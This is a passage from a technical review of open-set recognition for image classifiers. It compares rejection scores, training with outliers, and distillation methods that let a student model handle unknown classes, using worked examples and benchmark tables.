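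Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on the "unknown" probability limits open-space risk, measured in the space of activation vectors. The guarantee covers inputs that are far from the class means in that space, but inputs from an unknown class can be close to those means. Their example is an unfamiliar kind of shark, whose activations may be weak but have much the same pattern as those of a known shark. OpenMax therefore also keeps the ordinary threshold ε.

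The test of OpenMax used AlexNet, an early ImageNet network with about 57% accuracy, on 50,000 images from its 1,000 known classes and 30,000 unfamiliar images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Half of the unfamiliar images came from 360 real classes in an earlier edition of ImageNet. The other half were "fooling" images, artificial patterns that other researchers had generated to get high confidence from networks. The overall gain therefore includes results on fooling images, which a collection of unlabelled pet photographs would not contain.

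OpenMax also rejected many ImageNet pictures that the network had misclassified, especially pictures with several objects, such as one of a lizard and a jeep. So it, too, can confuse an ambiguous picture with a new class. OpenMax needs no retraining, but Bendale and Boult used a sample of unknown images to choose α, ε and the number of distances in the Weibull fit.

### Maximum logit and energy

Two simpler scores use the logits z_i directly:

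maximum logit = max_i z_i

energy score = log Σ_i exp(z_i)

Higher values mean that an input looks more familiar. Many papers put a minus sign in front of the energy score, so that low energy means familiar. The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K for K classes, so the two scores are always close. The maximum logit minus the energy score equals log MSP.

Adding the same number to every logit shows what softmax discards. In this table, the first row adds 5 to both of the fox's logits from the earlier example:

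| Logits (dog, cat) | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 8 | 8.13 |
| 3, 1 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 3 | 3.13 |

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities and their entropy unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score rises by 5, because the shift multiplies every exponential by e⁵ and the logarithm turns that factor into an added 5.

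A uniform shift is a simplification, however. With the usual training loss, each update changes the final-layer weights by amounts that sum to zero across classes, so training does not directly make the network raise all its logits together for familiar inputs. Pearce and colleagues measured the size of the features and found that they tend to be smaller for unfamiliar inputs.

This difference can help with the ambiguous pet that an entropy filter discards. Suppose a three-class classifier outputs logits of 4 for cat, 4 for dog and −8 for rabbit on a clear photograph of a cat beside a dog. A fox produces weaker features and gets 2 for dog and −1 for each of the other classes. MSP is 0.50 for the pets and 0.91 for the fox, so any MSP threshold that rejects the fox also rejects the pets. The maximum logits are 4 and 2, and the energy scores are 4.69 and 2.09, so a threshold of 3 on either score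 keeps the pets and rejects the fox. The advantage depends on the fox having weaker features than the pets.

Wang and colleagues found the same difference in size on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of bird species, but the resulting gains were modest. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using the maximum logit instead of MSP raised the average AUROC over six OOD datasets from 93.4% to 94.4%. On four open-set tests with withheld classes, it raised the average from 88.9% to 90.3%.

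### Distances from the training data

Distance scores compare an input's features φ(x), usually taken from just before the final layer, with those of the training data. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c), score = min_c d_c(x)

Here μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c, and Σ, which all classes share, is a covariance matrix that records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 3. An input 3 units from the mean in the first feature gets a score of 9, while an input 3 units away in the second gets only 1, because the second feature often varies that much.

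The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the k closest training examples:

score = (1/k) Σ_j ‖φ(x) − φ(x_j)‖

The nearest-neighbor score doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster, but it requires a stored set of training features to search. For both distance scores, a higher value means the input is less familiar. Unlike a threshold on the maximum logit or energy score, a threshold on either distance rejects any input far enough from the training data, however large its logits are, so the accepted region is bounded.

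The choice of score may depend on how much access the user has to the teacher. Someone who receives only probabilities can use MSP and entropy, while maximum logit and energy require the logits. The distance scores require internal features and a sample of the known-class training data, which the model's publisher may not have released.

### Does a better classifier reject better?

The designers of many open-set methods claimed large improvements over MSP, but they often compared their methods with poorly trained classifiers. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained three methods on the field's standard small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for rejecting the unknown ones. They then improved the ordinary classifier without using unknown classes, through longer training, more varied alterations of the training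 images, and label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others.

| Test | MSP, earlier result | MSP, better training | Maximum logit, better training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| SVHN house numbers | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 |

The values are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over five choices of known classes. In the first three tests, six classes were known and four unknown. In TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, 20 were known and 180 unknown. On CIFAR-10, better training raised the AUROC by over 22 points, and changing the score raised it by another 3.5. Averaged over these four tests and two others, the maximum logit's AUROC was within 0.03 points of that of an equally well-trained specialist method.

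Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated and therefore less confident about new classes. This argument is a reason to look for the link but doesn't prove it, because calibration concerns only inputs from known classes. A perfectly calibrated cat-and-dog classifier could still label a fox as a dog with any level of confidence.

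They also built a harder set of tests, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, because small collections such as CIFAR-10 leave it unclear what counts as a new class. A network trained on planes, cars, ships and trucks may reject a bee because the picture has different colours and textures. The benchmark instead grades unknown classes by how close they are in meaning to the known ones:

- For ImageNet, they used the database's tree of categories, in which "elephant" sits under "mammal" and "animal". They added up each candidate class's path distances to all 1,000 known classes, then chose 1,000 distant classes as the easy set and 1,000 close ones as the hard set.
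- For birds, they used 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The classifier learned 100 species, and they graded the other 100 by how many attributes they shared with a known species. They did the same for models of car and aircraft.

The classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft did not start from an ImageNet network, because ImageNet contains some of the classes meant to be unknown. With the maximum logit, AUROC was 88.3% for easy birds and 79.3% for hard ones, and 78.7% and 72.8% for the two ImageNet sets. The number of unknown classes mattered much less than their similarity to the known ones. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by only about 0.6 points.

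The correlation with accuracy was weaker on ImageNet across different kinds of network, at 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy one. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.99. A vision transformer did better than its accuracy would predict, but its earlier training had included some of the "unknown" classes.

Later work has limited the claim further. Wang and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, found a positive link between accuracy and OOD detection on small datasets but an inverse one on large datasets. Test design may explain part of the conflict, because many large OOD datasets also differ in image style. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that the link appeared to hold for classifiers that combine images and text, but not clearly for systems that locate objects in images. ViLD, the most accurate of those systems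 on known classes, was the worst at open-set recognition. Galil and colleagues had also found only a weak correlation among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy is therefore a sensible guide for choosing between two teachers of the same family trained on the same data, but a much poorer one for comparing different types of teacher.

### Four scores on three frozen networks

*Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, December 2025) varied both the score and the network in a comparison on CIFAR-10. It used airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog as the known classes and withheld frog, horse, ship and truck. Several withheld classes clearly resemble known ones, such as truck and automobile or horse and deer.

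They took three pretrained networks, froze them, and trained only a new final layer on the six known classes. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are convolutional networks, which detect local patterns and combine them. The third was the image half of CLIP. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.05 | 65.73 | 84.47 |
| Energy | 64.64 | 70.64 | 87.46 |
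| Mahalanobis | 48.10 | 49.06 | 87.68 |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 5) | 52.61 | 50.90 | 87.95 |

In this experiment, the representation mattered far more than the score, and the distance scores depended on it most. Switching from ResNet-50 to CLIP added over 24 points for MSP and nearly 40 for Mahalanobis distance. On CLIP, the best and worst scores were only 3.5 points apart. On ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance was slightly worse than guessing, and no score reached 65%. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that CLIP's features form compact clusters, which distance scores require, while those of the convolutional networks are more diffuse. They also scaled all features to unit length before measuring distances, which removed the differences in length that help the energy score.

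With a threshold that rejected 95% of the unknown images, energy on CLIP kept 62.4% of the known images, compared with 15.3% for energy on ResNet-50. Rejecting that many unknown images by MSP on ResNet-50 required a probability threshold of 0.9995, which kept only 12.7% of the known images.

These figures come from a student course project that tested only one set of withheld classes, and the ResNet-50 results are unusually poor. Vaze and colleagues reached 90.1% with MSP on CIFAR-10 using a small network trained from scratch on the known classes, so a frozen ResNet-50 is a weak basis for judging MSP in general. The withheld classes were also new only to the final layer, as with the pretrained networks that Li and colleagues compared. ImageNet contains frogs, ships and trucks, and CLIP's training images very probably did too, so CLIP's lead may reflect better features for these objects.

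The scores ranked quite differently in a medical test. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scores on a network partly retrained to classify types of epileptic seizure from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. The known classes were common types, and the unknown classes were four rare types. Mahalanobis distance had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.66, followed by energy at 0.64. MSP had the lowest, at 0.55. The gaps between the best scores were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. When the researchers instead withheld one of the common types from training, all seven scores had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58. The classifiers were only 55% to 74% accurate on the known types, and a better score probably could not have made up for that.

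### Choosing a threshold without knowing the share of unknown inputs

Bakhtiarvand and colleagues set their thresholds using known classes alone. They computed each score on recordings from patients reserved for validation and placed the threshold at the 5th percentile, so that about 5% of known inputs would fall below it. This method needs no examples of unknown classes and no estimate of how common they are. It controls how many known inputs are rejected, but not what proportion of the accepted inputs belong to unknown classes.

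The number of rejections gives some information about how many unknown inputs there are. Let π be their share of the transfer set. If the threshold rejects 5% of known inputs and a fraction t of unknown ones, the overall rejection rate is

r = 0.05(1 − π) + tπ

Since t cannot exceed 1, π must be at least (r − 0.05)/0.95. If the threshold rejects 24% of the unlabelled photographs, at least 20% of them are unknown. The true share may be much higher, because a poor score accepts most unknown inputs. The bound also fails if the known inputs in the transfer set look different from the validation data. For example, photographs of dogs in raincoats could raise the rejection rate even if the set contained no foxes.

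Choosing the best threshold requires knowing π and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a score is four times as common among pets as among foxes. If half the photographs show foxes, a photograph with that score has a 20% chance of showing a fox. If 90% show foxes, the chance is 69%, and if 1% do, it is about 0.25%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the classifier should accept the photograph when foxes make up 1% or 50% of the collection and reject it when they make up 90%. When the share is uncertain, one cautious choice is to set the threshold for the highest plausible share, though this rejects more photographs of pets.

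Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, separate the possible mistakes. Let P_0 be the estimated probability that an input is unknown, and P_j the probability that it belongs to known class j. Accepting the input as class c has two risks, and rejecting it has one:

- false acceptance, if the input is unknown: P_0
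- misidentification, if it belongs to another known class: the sum of P_j over all j other than c
- false rejection, if it belongs to any known class: 1 − P_0

Suppose the probabilities are 0.25 for unknown, 0.60 for dog and 0.15 for cat. If all mistakes are weighted equally, answering "dog" has a risk of 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 and rejecting has a risk of 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, so the classifier should answer. If a false acceptance is weighted four times as heavily as the other mistakes, the risk of answering rises to 4 × 0.25 + 0.15 = 1.15, and the classifier should reject. This is Chow's rule, which chooses the action with the lower expected loss. For a teacher, a false rejection loses a training example, whereas a false acceptance gives the student a wrong label, so the right weights depend partly on how plentiful the unlabelled data are.

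Computing P_0 requires an assumed share of unknown inputs, which Erlygin and colleagues set to 0.5 throughout. Their method leaves the system's acceptance threshold unchanged and ranks its decisions by risk, so that a person can review the riskiest ones. Each decision is ranked by a weighted sum of the risks relevant to it and a penalty for rejections that may be due to a poor-quality input. The weights are chosen on labelled validation data. They measure the ranking on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is a random one. On a face-recognition test at a threshold that accepted 10% of unknown faces, equal weights scored 0.44 and tuned weights scored 0.83.

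Tuning can also fit the weights too closely to the mix of errors in the validation data. On questions from Yahoo Answers, where nearly all the errors were false rejections, tuning raised the AUROC for finding false rejections from 0.53 to 0.90 but lowered the AUROC for finding false acceptances from 0.77 to 0.20, far worse than guessing. A teacher's filter tuned on such data would be poor at finding foxes labelled as dogs. Erlygin and colleagues recommend tuning the weights according to how serious each kind of error is in the intended use.

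## Training a classifier to leave room for unknown classes

If a trained classifier gives foxes and dogs the same features, no score computed from it can separate them. Someone who can still train the teacher can try to change its features by adding examples from outside the known classes or by giving the known examples less certain labels.

### Training with example outliers

Suppose the teacher's developer also has photographs of rabbits and horses. They belong to neither known class, so the developer can use them as outliers, meaning examples that the teacher should learn not to recognise. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich published a method of this kind in 2019 under the name outlier exposure. As van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) write it in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, the loss is

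loss = −(mean over known images of log p_y) − λ × (mean over outliers of (1/K) Σ_i log p_i)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and K is the number of known classes. The first part is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The second part is smallest when an outlier's probabilities are uniform, and λ, normally 0.5 for images, sets its weight.

If the teacher gives a rabbit probabilities of 0.88 for dog and 0.12 for cat, the rabbit contributes −½ (log 0.88 + log 0.12), or 1.12, before weighting. The minimum is log 2, or 0.69, when both probabilities are 0.5. Training therefore lowers the rabbit's "dog" logit and raises its "cat" logit until they are equal.

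Dhamija, Günther and Boult had proposed the entropic open-set loss in 2018. Van den Bergh and colleagues consider the two losses essentially equivalent, apart from how they weight the outliers. Both also affect the length of the feature vector, because a network can make an outlier's logits nearly equal by giving it very short features. Dhamija and colleagues' Objectosphere loss encourages this directly by adding a weighted penalty to the entropic loss:

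- for a known image, max(0, ξ − ‖φ‖²)
- for an outlier, ‖φ‖²

Here φ is the feature vector and ξ is the squared length that known images should reach.

A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary classifier with K + 1 outputs and label every outlier as the extra class.

None of these losses directly constrains predictions for classes absent from the outliers. A teacher trained with rabbits as outliers will give a fox nearly equal logits only if the fox produces similar features to a rabbit. Training on rabbits does not weaken any strong dog features that the fox's ears and muzzle may still produce. Aeroplanes would probably help even less, because the teacher could learn to give equal logits to anything with wings and still label the fox "dog". Van den Bergh and colleagues report that outlier exposure performed poorly in tests by Wang and colleagues, who attributed this to outliers that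 were too different from the unknown classes, or to unknown classes that were too similar to the known ones.

Small benchmarks can hide this weakness. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, van den Bergh and colleagues used four CIFAR-10 classes as known, 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown, and an equal number of other CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. With 50 unknown classes, MSP's AUROC was 91.6% after ordinary training, 98.2% after outlier exposure and 98.4% with an extra class. The outlier and unknown classes were different but both came from CIFAR-100, so the test is weak evidence of performance on unknown classes that look quite different from the outliers.

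### Magnitude collapse

Outliers can also be too similar to the known classes. Training can then shorten the features of known classes along with those of the outliers, a failure that Van den Bergh and colleagues named magnitude collapse. The features of the affected classes overlap with those of outliers, unknown inputs and other known classes. For example, wolves look like huskies, so if the outliers include wolves, a network that learns short features for wolves may learn them for huskies too, and then reject huskies or confuse them with other dogs.

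An extra class creates the opposite pressure, because the network must give outliers a high probability for an output of their own. With C outputs and zero biases, class c is certain to get a probability above 1 − ε if

‖φ‖ > [log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(C − 1)] / [‖w_c‖ cos α_c − max_j ‖w_j‖ cos α_j]

where w_c is the class's weight vector, α_c is its angle to the features, and the maximum covers the other classes. The denominator must be positive. Take three outputs with weight vectors of length 1, spread 120 degrees apart, and features that point directly at one of them. The denominator is 1.5, so features longer than about 3.5 guarantee a probability of 99%. A uniform target needs no length at all.

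Van den Bergh and colleagues compared five training methods, each combined with five scores. For the larger tests they used three selections of ImageNet classes, with the known, outlier and unknown classes becoming more similar from P1 to P3. They trained every network from scratch, so no earlier training could have included the unknown classes. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for the two harder selections and three of the scores. ARPL (adversarial reciprocal point learning) learns, for each class, a point in feature space that represents everything outside that class, and it uses no outliers. GHOST divides the top logit by a measure of how far the features are from those typical of the predicted class.

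| Training method | P2: MSP | P2: max. logit | P2: GHOST | P3: MSP | P3: max. logit | P3: GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| ARPL | 80.7 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 86.0 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Objectosphere | 85.1 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| Extra class | 84.5 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.4 |

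Outlier exposure was better than ordinary training on both selections when scored with MSP, but worse when scored with the maximum logit or GHOST, which depend on feature length. A developer who judged it by MSP alone would therefore miss this weakness. The extra class worked well with both the maximum logit and GHOST.

The differences on P3 are small, however. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on the known classes from 85.7% to 84.6%, and its AUROC with GHOST was 0.8 points below that of ordinary training. Van den Bergh and colleagues report repeated runs only for the small benchmarks, so these gaps are weak evidence that the damage is irreversible, as they describe it. The 3-point gap on P2 is more convincing, and they saw a similar pattern there with a transformer, a different kind of network.

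They also recommend the extra class as a baseline that works at every scale, but their results at a fixed threshold are less favourable. They chose each threshold on validation images and measured the share of all test images that the system either assigned to the correct known class or correctly rejected as unknown. On P2, the best score for the extra class reached 79.7%, against 80.0% for ordinary training. With MSP, it reached 65.2%, against 76.4%. One possible reason is that a threshold chosen on validation images that resemble the training outliers is too lenient for new classes.

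Training with outliers can reduce accuracy on known classes that resemble them. In a handwriting test, the known classes were the ten digits, the outliers were the letters a to m, and the unknown classes were n to z. The outliers "i" and "l" can look like a 1, and "g" like a 9. Ordinary training classified 94% to 98% of 1s correctly, depending on the score, compared with 66% to 87% for outlier exposure and 58% to 89% for Objectosphere. With the extra class, accuracy on 1s was as low as 67% for one score. But outlier exposure did slightly better than ordinary training on 9s, so resembling the outliers does not always harm a known class.

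Foxes and wolves would be the most informative outliers for a transfer set full of wild animals, but they would also be the most likely to make the cat-and-dog teacher reject some dogs.

### Teacher, explorer and student

A developer who has no suitable outliers to train on can generate artificial ones. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (Jang and Kim, 2021) does this, and also gives the student an "unknown" output that its teacher lacks.

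The teacher is an ordinary classifier trained only on the known classes. It gives almost every training image a probability close to 1 for the correct class, which leaves little difference between a typical dog and an odd one. Jang and Kim therefore raise the temperature in softmax, which lowers these probabilities and spreads them out. Let q be the resulting probability of the correct class for one image, and let q_low and q_high be the lowest and highest such values among the images that the teacher classified correctly. The student's target for the correct class is

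t = 0.7 + 0.3 × (q − q_low) / (q_high − q_low)

The target is 1 − t for "unknown" and zero for every other class. If the teacher misclassified the image, t takes its minimum value of 0.7. Jang and Kim chose this minimum so that the student would not lose its ability to classify.

Suppose q ranges from 0.4 to 0.9. An image of a dog with a q of 0.8 gets a target of 0.94 for dog and 0.06 for unknown, while one with a q of 0.5 gets 0.76 and 0.24. If the second image has a lower q because the dog looks like a cat, the student's targets don't show this, since all the probability not assigned to dog goes to "unknown". The method thus treats ambiguity between known classes as a hint of novelty, although the teacher is uncertain about a blurred pet and a fox for different reasons.

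These hints come only from known images. To provide examples outside the known classes, Jang and Kim add an explorer, a generative adversarial network. Its generator G turns random numbers z into images, and its discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. The generator minimises the average of

log(1 − D(G(z))) + λ × BCE(u, S(G(z)))

where S gives the student's outputs, u is a target of 1 for "unknown" and 0 for each known class, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question. The first term falls when the discriminator takes the image for a real one, and the second falls when the student classifies it as unknown. The discriminator has the opposing aim. It maximises the average of log D(x) over real images x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones.

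For each image, the student minimises

−Σ_y [t_y log s_y + (1 − t_y) log(1 − s_y)]

over the known classes and "unknown", where s_y is its output for class y. (The paper prints the last factor as 1 − log s_y, presumably by mistake.) Real images have the targets from the teacher, and generated images have a target of 1 for "unknown". The student trains on a generated image only if all its known-class outputs for that image are below 0.3. The student and explorer train in alternation, so the generated images keep changing.

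The 0.3 limit prevents the student from learning that a realistic generated dog is unknown. But it also excludes any fox-like image that the student confidently labels "dog", which is the mistake that most needs correcting. The explorer isn't trained to find such images either, since its loss rewards images that the student already tends to reject. The student can still learn tighter boundaries, because the discriminator pushes the generated images towards the real ones.

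At test time, the student compares each class's logit with the average logit of the other classes. It accepts the top class if the difference exceeds that class's threshold, which Jang and Kim set to accept 95% of the class's training images. An optional rule also rejects any image with a high enough "unknown" output.

In one experiment, Jang and Kim trained the system on the digits 0 to 5 and then showed it 6 to 9. Most of the unseen digits had clearly higher "unknown" outputs than the known ones, and about 14% scored above 0.9. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, on the standard small benchmarks. In the middle column, the student has a separate yes-or-no output for each class but no teacher or explorer.

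| Test | Softmax | Student alone | Teacher, explorer and student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97.8 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| SVHN house numbers | 88.6 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 90.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 73.0 | 73.3 |

The yes-or-no outputs account for most of the improvement. The teacher and explorer together added 4.4 points on CIFAR+10 but almost nothing on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The softmax baseline was also weak. With MSP alone, the better-trained classifiers of Vaze and colleagues did about as well as the full system on CIFAR-10 and over 9 points better on TinyImageNet.

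Jang and Kim also tested the parts separately, using F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged over the known classes and "unknown". With digits as the known classes and letters as the unknown ones, the teacher's targets alone improved F1, but the explorer alone did not. With four classes of CIFAR-10 known and up to 100 classes of CIFAR-100 unknown, the explorer alone made almost no difference or lowered F1, and the gain from the teacher's targets disappeared when the unknown classes were most numerous. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, probably because the teacher's targets train the student to recognise "unknown" to some extent before the explorer starts to rely on the student's output.

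### Several synthetic unknown classes

*Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns* (Jang, 2021) objects that the generator in Jang's earlier work with Kim produced images that were too similar within each round of training. Jang's student therefore has ten synthetic unknown classes instead of one "unknown" output. The generator receives the number of one of these classes along with its random input and must make an image that the student assigns to that class, which encourages ten different kinds of image.

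The teacher's soft labels also have to leave room for the synthetic classes. Jang adds ten outputs with negligible weights to the teacher, one for each synthetic class, and uses a temperature of 5. Suppose the teacher's logits for a dog are 20 for dog, 5 for cat and about 0 for each synthetic class. At a temperature of 1, the ten synthetic classes together have a probability of practically zero. At a temperature of 5, they share about 15%. Jang leaves out the true labels. Training on them would push the student back towards certainty.

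To detect unknown inputs, Jang combines the two models:

unknown score = (1 − teacher's highest known-class probability) × (student's total probability for the synthetic classes)

Because the score multiplies the two factors, it can stay low when the teacher is confident, even if the student gives the synthetic classes a high probability. If the teacher labels a fox "dog" with a probability of 0.99 and the student gives the synthetic classes 0.9, the score is only 0.009. An odd-looking dog for which these probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30 scores 0.09, ten times as much. During training, the student likewise learns only from those generated images for which the teacher's confidence is below a threshold that 99% of known training images exceed. Jang reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks, but the design gives little protection against unknown classes that the teacher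 confidently mistakes for known ones.

### Which known images should have uncertain labels?

Label smoothing, which Vaze and colleagues used in their improved training, replaces a certain label with

(1 − ε) × (original label) + ε × (uniform label)

and normally uses the same ε for every image. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, vary it. They measure how far the strongest rival class is ahead of the correct one, u = p_rival − p_correct, and set

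ε_i = 2ε × sigmoid(−|α| u)

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and α controls how strongly ε responds to u. With a base ε of 0.3 and an α of 3, an image that the classifier gets right by a margin of 0.9 has an ε_i of 0.56. One that it gets wrong by 0.5 has an ε_i of 0.11.

The confusing images get the most certain labels, which is the reverse of what Jang and Kim do. Bahavan and colleagues apply the labels before fitting the final classifier, while they train features to gather around class centres. At this stage, a more certain label pulls an image more strongly towards its own class. They argue that images near a rival class need this pull most, and that compact classes leave more space between them for unknown inputs. Jang and Kim's method instead gives these images a large "unknown" share, which teaches the student that the edges of a class may contain something new.

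The results favour the sharper labels only slightly. Bahavan and colleagues added their rule to four training methods and tested them on the birds, cars and aircraft of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. With the SpHOR method and maximum-logit scoring, AUROC rose from 82.2% to 83.0% on easy birds and from 70.9% to 71.5% on hard ones. Another method, ConOSR, did slightly worse on easy birds with the rule. Most changes were no larger than the variation over three runs. The largest gain they report is a relative 4.7%, from 64.5 to 67.5 on a measure that combines classification with rejection.

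### Mixed images and asymmetric distillation

Combining known images is an easy way to produce unfamiliar ones. CutMix, a common training technique, pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each covers. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (Jia, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested CutMix on seven networks with TinyImageNet. CutMix raised accuracy on the known classes by 0.3 to 3.4 points but lowered AUROC by 0.4 to 5.9 points, a clear exception to the rule that a more accurate classifier is better at rejecting unknown classes.

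Jia and colleagues found that training with images mixed from two photographs made feature vectors shorter and logits smaller, which narrowed the gap between known and unknown inputs. Distillation from a teacher trained without mixed images reversed only part of this effect. The teacher was also unreliable on mixed images, sometimes giving one class a probability above 95% when two were present and sometimes choosing a class that was in neither photograph.

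Asymmetric distillation differs from ordinary distillation in two ways. First, the student receives only the mixed image, while the teacher also receives the two originals. An extra loss trains the student's features for the mixture to share information with the teacher's features for each original, weighted by that original's share of the mixture. Second, when the teacher assigns a mixture to a class that neither original belongs to, the student's target becomes half the mixed label and half a uniform distribution.

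In a four-class problem, if the teacher labels a mixture of 60% dog and 40% cat as a rabbit, the student's targets are 0.425 for dog, 0.325 for cat and 0.125 for each of the other two classes. These targets are the average of the mixture's proportions and a uniform distribution. Like outlier exposure, the uniform part is meant to weaken the student's response to an image with no clear sign of a known class. It applies only when the teacher makes a visible mistake. If the teacher is confident about one of the two classes present, the target doesn't change.

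Jia and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the teacher and a smaller ResNet-18 as the student. They added the parts one at a time:

| Training | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 84.3 | 82.8 |
| With CutMix | 87.4 | 81.0 |
| With CutMix and ordinary distillation | 88.8 | 82.5 |
| With the original images for the teacher | 87.8 | 84.8 |
| With the new targets as well | 87.3 | 85.3 |

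Showing the teacher the originals brought most of the improvement in AUROC. The new targets added 0.5 points, about as much as the result varied when Jia and colleagues changed the weights of the two extra losses. Ordinary distillation without mixed images reached 86.6% accuracy and 84.2% AUROC, so the complete method gained about one point over a much simpler one.

### Whether the ability to reject passes to the student

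The same experiments suggest that a student can acquire some of its teacher's ability to reject unknown classes. Without mixed images, distillation raised AUROC for all seven networks, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The distilled ResNet-18 scored 84.2%, compared with 83.8% for a ResNet-50 trained alone.

Bhardwaj, Pimpale and colleagues (2020) examined the question more directly in *Empowering Knowledge Distillation via Open Set Recognition*, training networks to recognise ten kinds of object from point clouds (sets of points in three-dimensional space). The student had about a fifth as many parameters as the teacher. Most of the networks rejected an input when its MSP was below 0.5. Two of the students also trained on artificial unknowns. To make these, the researchers blended two to four point clouds from different known classes and labelled each blend as an eleventh class.

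| Model | Known inputs classified correctly (%) | Unknown inputs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 93.39 | 7.07 |
| Student trained alone | 85.13 | 5.55 |
| Distilled student | 87.44 | 9.49 |
| Student trained with blends | 85.68 | 18.79 |
| Distilled student trained with blends | 86.78 | 16.06 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that distillation alone can transfer open-set ability. The distilled student rejected more unknown inputs than the student trained without distillation. It was not simply rejecting more of everything, because the threshold lowered its accuracy on known inputs by 1.3 points, from 88.7%, compared with 2.0 points for the other student.

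"Transfer" overstates this effect, because the teacher rejected only 7% of unknown inputs, fewer than the distilled student did, and so had little ability to pass on. Soft labels probably helped the student learn better features for the known classes, which also separated the unknown ones a little better. Training with blends had a much larger effect, and adding distillation to it improved accuracy but reduced rejection from 18.8% to 16.1%. The distillation loss covered only the ten known classes, so the teacher's targets did not help the student with the eleventh. Even the best of these students accepted more than four-fifths of the unknown inputs.

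In both studies, the teacher produced targets only for known-class examples and for artificial examples made from them, so neither study tested a transfer set that included real examples of an unknown class, such as foxes.

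## Combining teachers that each know only some of the classes

The cat-and-dog teacher has no output for foxes, but a wildlife park may have a classifier that does. A student that learns from both could recognise all three animals, which neither teacher can do alone. *Unifying Heterogeneous Classifiers with Distillation* (Vongkulbhisal, Vinayavekhin and Visentini-Scarzanella, 2019) studies the general problem. Several organisations have each trained a classifier on private data, with their own architecture and list of classes. They share the classifiers and the class names but not the data. Someone else must then train one student to recognise every class on the combined list, using only unlabelled images.

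### Zeros and dustbins

Distillation compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's class by class, so the student needs a target for "fox" on every image. A teacher that knows only cats and dogs does not provide one, and the simplest fix is to set the target to zero. The student then trains as if the teacher had ruled out "fox", although the teacher has no evidence against it. Vongkulbhisal and colleagues call this improper supervision, because the image may well show a fox.

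The specialist models of Hinton and colleagues avoid the problem with a dustbin class, a single extra label for everything outside a specialist's subject. Each specialist trains on examples of both the classes in its subject and the dustbin class. For a fox, a cat-and-dog specialist might give 0.90 to the dustbin, 0.08 to dog and 0.02 to cat. The student can match the 0.90 with its combined probability for all the classes outside the specialist's subject, so training doesn't push down its probability for fox.

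However, the dustbin requires every organisation to collect a large and varied set of images from outside its subject and to plan for the extra class before training. Classifiers already released usually lack one. Like any method trained on example outliers, a dustbin may also fail to respond to a fox if its training images included nothing similar.

### A teacher's output as part of a larger distribution

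Vongkulbhisal and colleagues instead work with teachers that have no dustbin. Let q be the distribution over the union of all the lists, which is what the student needs, and let L_i be the list of teacher i. Teacher i always chooses from L_i, so one can read its output as the probability of each class on the assumption that the true class is in L_i:

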